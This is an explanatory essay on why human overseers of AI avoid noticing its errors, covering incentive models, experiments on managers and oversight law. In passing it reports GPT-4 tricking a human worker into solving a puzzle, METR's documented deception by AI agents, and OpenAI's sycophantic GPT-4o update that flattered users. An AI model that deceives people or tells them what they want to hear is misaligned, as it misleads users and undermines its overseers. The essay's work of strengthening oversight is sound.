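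The accusation against those who stress the danger is no better supported. In the Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that frightening stories about AI reveal more about people than about language models. Gefter's example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, tricked a human worker into solving a visual puzzle for it. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading". But an error in one story doesn't show why people tell it, and it doesn't affect other evidence, such as the incidents of deception by AI agents that METR has documented.

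Party loyalty may influence how both Democrats and Republicans judge the risks of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious. Loyalty could be making Democrats exaggerate the risks, Republicans play them down, or both. The poll can't show which, because nobody knows what share of people would call the risks very serious if party loyalty had no influence.

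Even a proven motive would not show that a belief is false. Whether AI is dangerous depends on what AI systems can do and how people control them, so a person with a selfish reason to warn about it can still be right. But the motive does change how much others can learn from the warning.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert has an 80% chance of warning about the danger if it is real and a 10% chance if it is not. A warning then multiplies the odds by 8, which raises the listener's estimate to 8/17, or about 47%. If the expert profits from alarm and has a 40% chance of warning even when the danger is not real, the odds only double, and the estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If the expert is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, the estimate stays at 10%.

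The motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to lower their estimate below 10%. Likewise, if an executive with valuable shares would say that AI is safe whether or not it is, listeners should ignore the reassurance but not treat it as a sign of danger. A statement deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it, as when a researcher leaves a well-paid job to warn the public. That researcher is probably sincere, but could still be wrong.

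An experiment could test both accusations by randomly assigning people a financial stake. Some participants would receive shares in an AI company, others a payment that grows if governments restrict AI, and a third group neither. Everyone could then choose whether to read a short, free summary of the case that AI is dangerous and another of the case that it is not. There would be some evidence for both accusations if the shareholders skipped the case for danger more often than the group with no stake did, and those who would gain from restrictions skipped the case against danger more often than that group did.

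## What does avoidance do to human oversight, and what makes people look?

Many companies and laws rely on human oversight, in which a person is meant to catch an AI system's mistakes before they do harm. For example, a finance manager signs off on a budget an AI drafted, or a loan officer approves an AI's recommendation. Oversight relies on the overseer wanting to find errors, but an overseer who finds one can lose a bonus, miss a deadline or damage their reputation for choosing good systems.

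### How an overseer ends up not looking

Suppose a recruitment manager oversees an AI system that sorts job applications and receives a free audit of it by email. The audit has a 10% chance of showing serious bias. If it does, the manager will have to stop the system and redo months of work, and will personally lose 30 units. If the bias stays in place, someone outside the company has a 10% chance of discovering it. The manager would then lose 100 units if they hadn't known about the bias, or 400 if they had known and done nothing.

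| What the manager does | Expected cost to the manager |
|---|---|
| Opens the audit and fixes any bias | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Opens the audit and ignores any bias | 0.1 × 0.1 × 400 = 4 |
| Doesn't open the audit | 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 |

A manager who opens the audit and sees the bias must either pay to fix it or risk the larger penalty. Leaving the email unopened avoids both. If the bias would do 200 units of harm to applicants, the manager saves 2 units by not looking and exposes the applicants to an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20 units.

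This manager may have no feelings about the AI at all. The calculation leaves out peace of mind, which would only give the manager more reason to leave the audit unopened.

Other overseers don't check because checking is hard work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which checking takes workers effort and their institution judges them on results. Even rational workers can then delegate too much and check too little, and a tiny difference in how well two people can verify an AI's work can make them behave very differently. An employer could help these workers by doing the check and giving them the result, but that wouldn't help the recruitment manager, who already has the result and doesn't want to read it.

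### When colleagues look away too

Overseers usually work in groups, but colleagues may not notice what one person ignores. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013) showed in *Groupthink* that one member's denial can make denial more attractive to the rest.

In the model, members of a group decide whether to work on a shared project. Each member's payoff, before subtracting the cost of their own work, is

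θ × [α × e + (1 − α) × E],

where e is 1 if the member works and 0 if not, E is the average of e among the others, and α is the weight of the member's own work. The value of the work, θ, depends on whether the project is sound. People also enjoy or dread the payoff they expect before it arrives, which is a form of belief-based utility.

Suppose a team is developing an AI product. Work on it is worth θ = 10 if the product is sound and θ = −10 if it has a serious fault, because selling a faulty product would ruin the company. At first, everyone thinks there is a 90% chance the product is sound. Working costs each member 1 unit, α is 0.2, and people feel a quarter of their expected payoff in advance.

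Test results then reveal the fault to everyone. A realist accepts the results and stops working. A member in denial explains them away or forgets them, stays 90% confident and keeps working. In practical terms, denial lowers the member's own payoff by 3 units, with 1 from the wasted work and 0.2 × 10 = 2 from the damage that work does to the member.

If all the others are realists, they stop working, and a realist expects a payoff of 0. A member in denial expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8. A quarter of that is 2.2, which is less than the practical cost of 3, so being a realist is better. Even complete certainty that the product was sound would be worth only 2.5.

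If all the others are in denial, they keep working on the faulty product. A realist now expects to lose 0.8 × 10 = 8 because of them, while a member in denial expects to gain 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. The difference is 16, and a quarter of that is 4, which is more than 3. Denial is now the better choice because the colleagues' denial has made the truth more frightening, although the evidence and the practical loss from denial have not changed.

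Denial spreads in this way only if θ is negative when the news is bad, so that people who ignore the news harm the rest of the group. If the faulty product were still worth something, with θ = 2, colleagues who kept working would benefit the realist. If the others went into denial, the difference in expected payoff between denial and realism would fall from about 9 to 7.6. Bénabou calls the general rule the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

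For the same group to be able to settle into either realism or denial, the harm from other people's denial must also be large enough. With q as the initial chance that the project is sound, and θH and θL as the values of θ after good and bad news, the condition is

(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL).

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Both outcomes are then possible if people feel between about 19% and 30% of their expected payoff in advance. Below that range everyone faces the facts, and above it nobody does.

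The model implies that denial is most likely in groups whose members share a fate and can't easily leave. It also implies that attitudes spread from managers to their staff, because managers' decisions affect staff more than staff's decisions affect managers. A junior tester whose job depends on a director's product has more reason to share the director's optimism than the director has to share the tester's doubts.

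In Bénabou's basic model, everyone receives the bad news, so the avoidance is cognitive. In a second version, which covers physical avoidance, people prefer to learn about risks late, and ignorance spreads when one person's decision to stay uninformed increases the risks others bear.

Neither version tests real companies, and Bénabou noted that no formal study had yet measured motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. Some of the best evidence comes from the American housing bubble. Cheng and colleagues found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than lawyers or financial analysts outside the business. People who expected a crash would hardly have put their own money into a house. Employees who praise an AI product at work may only be trying to please their boss, so their private choices would likewise be better evidence of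 what they believe.

### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organisational chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that, in an experiment with more than 1,200 managers, participants identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers described an AI as an employee. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article about the same experiment for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that the differences between groups were generally too small to be statistically significant.

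In that experiment, from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. The researchers labelled the documents as the work of an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee.

Before the experiment, 23% of the managers surveyed said their company listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The AI employee label made a clear difference only among managers from these companies. The table compares the AI employee and AI tool labels using an accuracy score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors.

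| | All managers | AI not on chart | AI on chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI tool label | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Change in accuracy with the AI employee label | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Change in share requesting a second review (points) | +3 | −3 | +22 |
| Change in responsibility assigned to oneself (points) | −2 | +1 | −9 |
| Change in responsibility assigned to the AI (points) | +3 | +2 | +8 |

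Combining the two kinds of company gives almost exactly the overall result, since 0.77 × 0.015 − 0.23 × 0.069 is about −0.004. The fall of 0.069 from 0.44 is the 16% drop that Krass reports for companies that already had AI employees. BCG's 18% probably comes from the managers at those companies, because the shifts in responsibility that BCG reports match theirs and the share of errors they caught fell by 19%, from 0.37 to about 0.30. The drop that Fortune reported therefore appears to apply to a minority of managers.

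Of the 1,261 managers in the survey, 713 passed an attention check and submitted reviews. If 23% of them came from companies with AI on the chart, each of the three groups had only about 55 such managers. The difference between the two kinds of company was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but a result from so few people could easily change in a larger study.

The researchers also couldn't assign managers to companies. Companies with AI on the chart tended to be larger, and their managers were more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, daily AI use and working in the technology industry didn't explain the pattern, but something else about these companies still could.

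Avoidance is an unlikely explanation because almost everyone asked for a second review when it was free, and people who didn't want to know about errors probably wouldn't have asked a colleague to look for them. In the version shown in the table, managers who requested a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, but lost three if they had caught more. At companies with AI on the chart, the AI employee label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to make the choice that earned or saved tickets.

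A loss of personal responsibility fits the results better. A manager who thinks of the AI as a tool checks its draft as if it were their own work, while one who thinks of it as a subordinate may leave part of the job to someone else. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." But a company can't discipline software, so it may find afterwards that no one took responsibility for the work.

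This result need not conflict with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people take more responsibility when they work with an AI. They compared an AI partner with a human partner, whereas the main result here compares two descriptions of an AI. In the full sample, managers assigned themselves about 58% of the responsibility with an AI employee and 56% with a human one, a small difference in the same direction as Nyilasy and colleagues' finding.

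### When managers punish disagreement

Overseers may also stop looking because their own managers penalise them for acting on what they find. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam. Managers gave smaller bonuses to decision-makers who used their own judgement instead of following an AI's recommendation, even when this led to a better decision.

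According to TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, these decision-makers had also put in more effort. The press accounts don't give the number of participants or the size of the penalty, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect was. The study was also a laboratory experiment, and a real manager who works with someone for years may learn to value their judgement.

Even a modest penalty for overriding the AI can make checking its recommendations pointless. Suppose overriding a bad recommendation earns a worker 5 extra units for the better result but costs 8 in lost bonus. The worker will follow the AI whether or not the recommendation is good, so learning that it is bad has no practical value to them. If they also dislike knowingly making a bad decision, they have a reason not to check.

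Workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) described similar pressure from AI systems that assign shifts and resources. They felt that following the system had become the default and that departing from it had negative consequences. They also had fewer conversations with managers and colleagues in which they could raise concerns or negotiate exceptions. Their managers had a reasonable concern, since one person's departure from a schedule can disrupt everyone else's work. A manager acting on that concern can discourage people from reporting the AI's errors without wanting to hide them.

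### OpenAI's flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI decided to launch the model. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but its scores on standard tests were generally good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this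 "the wrong call".

The company seems to have trusted good news and discounted bad news, but an honest mistake about what the user tests meant could have led to the same decision. Suppose the staff first thought there was a 10% chance that the update had a serious fault, and that testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty update as about a sound one. The testers' unease should have raised the estimate to 25%. If good user ratings are four times as likely for a sound update as for a faulty one, they would then lower the estimate to about 8%, and launching would look reasonable.

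But people often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model might get good ratings because it flatters them. If good ratings were equally likely whether or not the model was sycophantic, they would be no evidence against sycophancy, and the estimate should have stayed at 25%. Someone could make this mistake even if they didn't want the update to succeed.

The testers' doubts were also vague. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that models often behave oddly during development, and that it can be hard to pin down what is wrong. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and that most of the signals other than the testers' doubts looked good.

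The missing test for sycophancy is more suggestive of avoidance, since a company can avoid learning about a problem by not testing for it. But it could also reflect ordinary priorities. Evidence of a motive would be stronger if staff had turned down a test that was ready and easy to run, or had launched other updates because of equally vague praise from testers. After the release, staff looked at user reports and withdrew the update within days, which suggests they were not determined to avoid knowing about the problem.

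OpenAI wrote the account itself and had an interest in presenting the launch as an honest mistake. Still, it admits to overruling its own testers, which reflects badly on the company. It also promised to block future launches over such doubts, even when the measurements look good. A rule like that can help whichever explanation is right, because the company commits to it before anyone is hoping for a particular launch to go ahead.

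In June 2024, well before this launch, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that people could lose control of AI systems and that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns in public.

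Some of the signatories criticised how these companies handle risk while still depending on them for income. This suggests that having a stake in AI doesn't always lead to denial, which fits Bénabou's model, where the same group can settle into either denial or realism. But the people who voice fears may not be the ones who decide whether to launch, and an executive can hear every warning and still give it too little weight.

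### What the law expects of overseers

The recruitment manager left the audit unopened partly because ignorance reduced the penalty. Courts in the United States can remove that advantage by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge under the doctrine of willful blindness.

The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to search for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, where a person knows of a serious risk but does nothing to avoid confirming it, and from negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not.

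If a court treated the recruitment manager as having known about the bias, the expected loss from not looking would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 400 = 4 units instead of 1. Opening the audit and fixing any bias would then have the lowest expected loss, at 3. But the doctrine would probably not apply, because the manager thinks there is only a 10% chance of serious bias, which is not a high probability. The manager might still be liable for negligence. The doctrine works best against people who are already fairly sure what they would find.

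The European Union's AI Act instead requires oversight in advance. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many that employers use to select staff and banks use to assess credit.

This duty does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July 2026, postponed it. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). But companies must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

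When the duty does apply, it may improve overseers' ability more than their willingness. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2024) examines proposals for the Act from before the text was final. The proposals called for overseers with the competence and authority to override an AI, but gave little guidance on how to make oversight effective. Laux identifies wrong incentives as a separate problem from lack of competence. The recruitment manager could understand the system perfectly and have full authority to stop it, and still leave the audit unopened.

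The final Act also requires companies that provide high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. For example, an employer's bonus scheme could encourage the bias, and a warning from the provider wouldn't change that scheme.

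Ineffective oversight can also raise other people's trust. Laux cites research by Aoki suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they know that a human is involved. A job applicant who has avoided no information may therefore trust a system too much because a manager oversees it, without knowing that the manager has never opened the audit.

### Helping people notice errors

Warnings are the simplest remedy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments with an imaginary medical diagnosis. In the first, 175 students classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about 10 of them, all with 40% dark cells. The students then classified another 25 samples without help.

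Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second half of the misleading samples that came with AI advice, students who had read about the errors made fewer mistakes than those who had read nothing about accuracy. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first half or after the AI advice stopped.

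The students who read "20% wrong" and those who read "80% correct" did not differ significantly in any part of the task, although according to the article's abstract, emphasising errors worked better than emphasising accuracy. The experiment is better evidence for giving people an error rate than for any particular wording.

Afterwards, students who had received no information estimated that the AI was wrong 22.3% of the time. The true figure was 16.7%, and both informed groups were further off, at 27.3% and 35%. The uninformed students had noticed roughly how often the AI failed but still followed some of its bad advice. An overseer can know an AI's overall error rate without knowing which answers to reject.

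In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. That group made fewer errors than people who had the AI and the warning, so the warning reduced the harm from bad advice but did not eliminate it.

These participants could not decline the warning and had nothing to gain from the AI being right. The same is true of the participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where cards about AI risks lowered trust. Both studies show that warnings can help people who would otherwise pay too little attention, but not that warnings help people who would rather not know.

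Showing information by default is a stronger measure because it makes physical avoidance harder. If the audit's main result appeared on the recruitment manager's screen each morning, the manager could no longer claim not to have seen it. That would leave only the first two options in the calculation, and fixing the bias would be cheaper than ignoring it. In the game by Dana, Weber and Kuang, people were much fairer when they saw the other person's payment automatically than when they had to click to reveal it.

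When a result is displayed by default, a manager who wants to avoid it can still ignore it or explain it away. Even people who don't want to avoid information can miss it when it is shown to them, as Spillner and colleagues found with their hidden instruction. A short result shown when the overseer has to make a decision is probably more useful than a long report that opens automatically.

### Giving people a reason to look

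An employer can weaken the motive to avoid information by making it easier to act on. If the company gave the recruitment manager extra staff and extended the deadline whenever an audit revealed a problem, the manager's loss from fixing the bias might fall from 30 units to 5. The expected loss from opening the audit would then be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units, less than the 1 unit from leaving it closed. The company would have to pay for the extra staff, but the applicants would no longer bear the expected loss of 20.

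Rewarding independent judgement can also help. In an experiment with 180 participants, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that such rewards reduced overreliance on AI and improved the combined performance of people and AI. However, a fixed reward led people to pursue the money at the expense of good decisions, so paying employees a bonus for every override would probably lead to unnecessary overrides.

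Ordinary performance pay can have the opposite effect. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices with advice from an algorithm. People relied on the advice more when they had financial incentives than when they received fixed pay. That may be sensible if the advice is good. It is also consistent with the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, whose participants relied less on a very poor AI when accuracy earned them money. But pay that depends on one particular outcome can discourage people from looking, as Chan's repayment bonus did.

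Employers should therefore ask how finding a fault in the AI affects an employee's pay. If loan officers earned a bonus for well-documented decisions, including decisions to override the AI, learning that it discriminates would not put their pay at risk. The penalty experiment suggests that managers need to change their behaviour too, since a formal right to disagree does little good if using it lowers an employee's pay.

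Accountability can give people another reason to look. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for each AI agent's work and setting minimum standards for reviewing it. They cite earlier research in which people examined information more carefully when they expected someone to evaluate their judgement. Their own experiment didn't test these measures, so the recommendation is reasonable but unproven for AI employees.

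Whether people look depends partly on what they are held accountable for. If the company charged the recruitment manager 3 units for failing to review an audit, the manager would lose 1 + 3 = 4 units by not looking, and would do better to look and fix any bias. If the company instead blamed managers for every fault they reported, the manager would lose more than 30 units by acting, and would leave the audit unread. Nyilasy and colleagues similarly recommend safe channels for reporting near misses that focus on finding out what went wrong rather than on punishment.

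Companies should protect whistle-blowers and appoint devil's advocates before there is any bad news. Bénabou's model explains why organisations may want to do this even if everyone would later prefer to silence these critics. A team that waits until a product is in trouble may already have too much to lose from the truth.

### Auditors with less to lose

An employer can also give the job of checking for AI failures to someone who doesn't benefit from the AI's success. Laux calls the general approach "institutionalised distrust". Democracies limit terms of office and divide power because officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and these constraints give citizens better reasons to trust the system as a whole. Laux proposes designing AI oversight, mainly in public institutions, on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or corrupt too.

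Some overseers take part in a decision, like a doctor who considers an AI's diagnosis. Others review it afterwards, like an auditor who examines a hospital's records. An auditor has no earlier diagnosis to defend and won't have to reorganise the ward if the system turns out to be faulty. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may go easy on the developer to get hired again. Laux therefore suggests rotating auditors, but notes that frequent changes could leave them with too little experience of the systems they examine.

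Laux also recommends collective decisions, reasoning that several people are harder to corrupt than one. This works only if their reasons for looking away differ. Suppose each of three overseers has a 30% chance of ignoring a fault. If those chances are independent, all three ignore it 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If all three depend on the same bonus and look away together, they ignore it 30% of the time. Going by Bénabou's model, each may also make the others more likely to look away.

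Separate auditors address the motive for avoidance more directly than warnings do, but no experiment in this literature has compared auditors who have a stake in an AI system with auditors who have none. Laux calls for more research on how incentives affect overseers. To start testing this, a company could give the same audit data to its product team and to outside reviewers paid fixed fees, and record whether each group opens the files on known faults and how many of those faults it reports.
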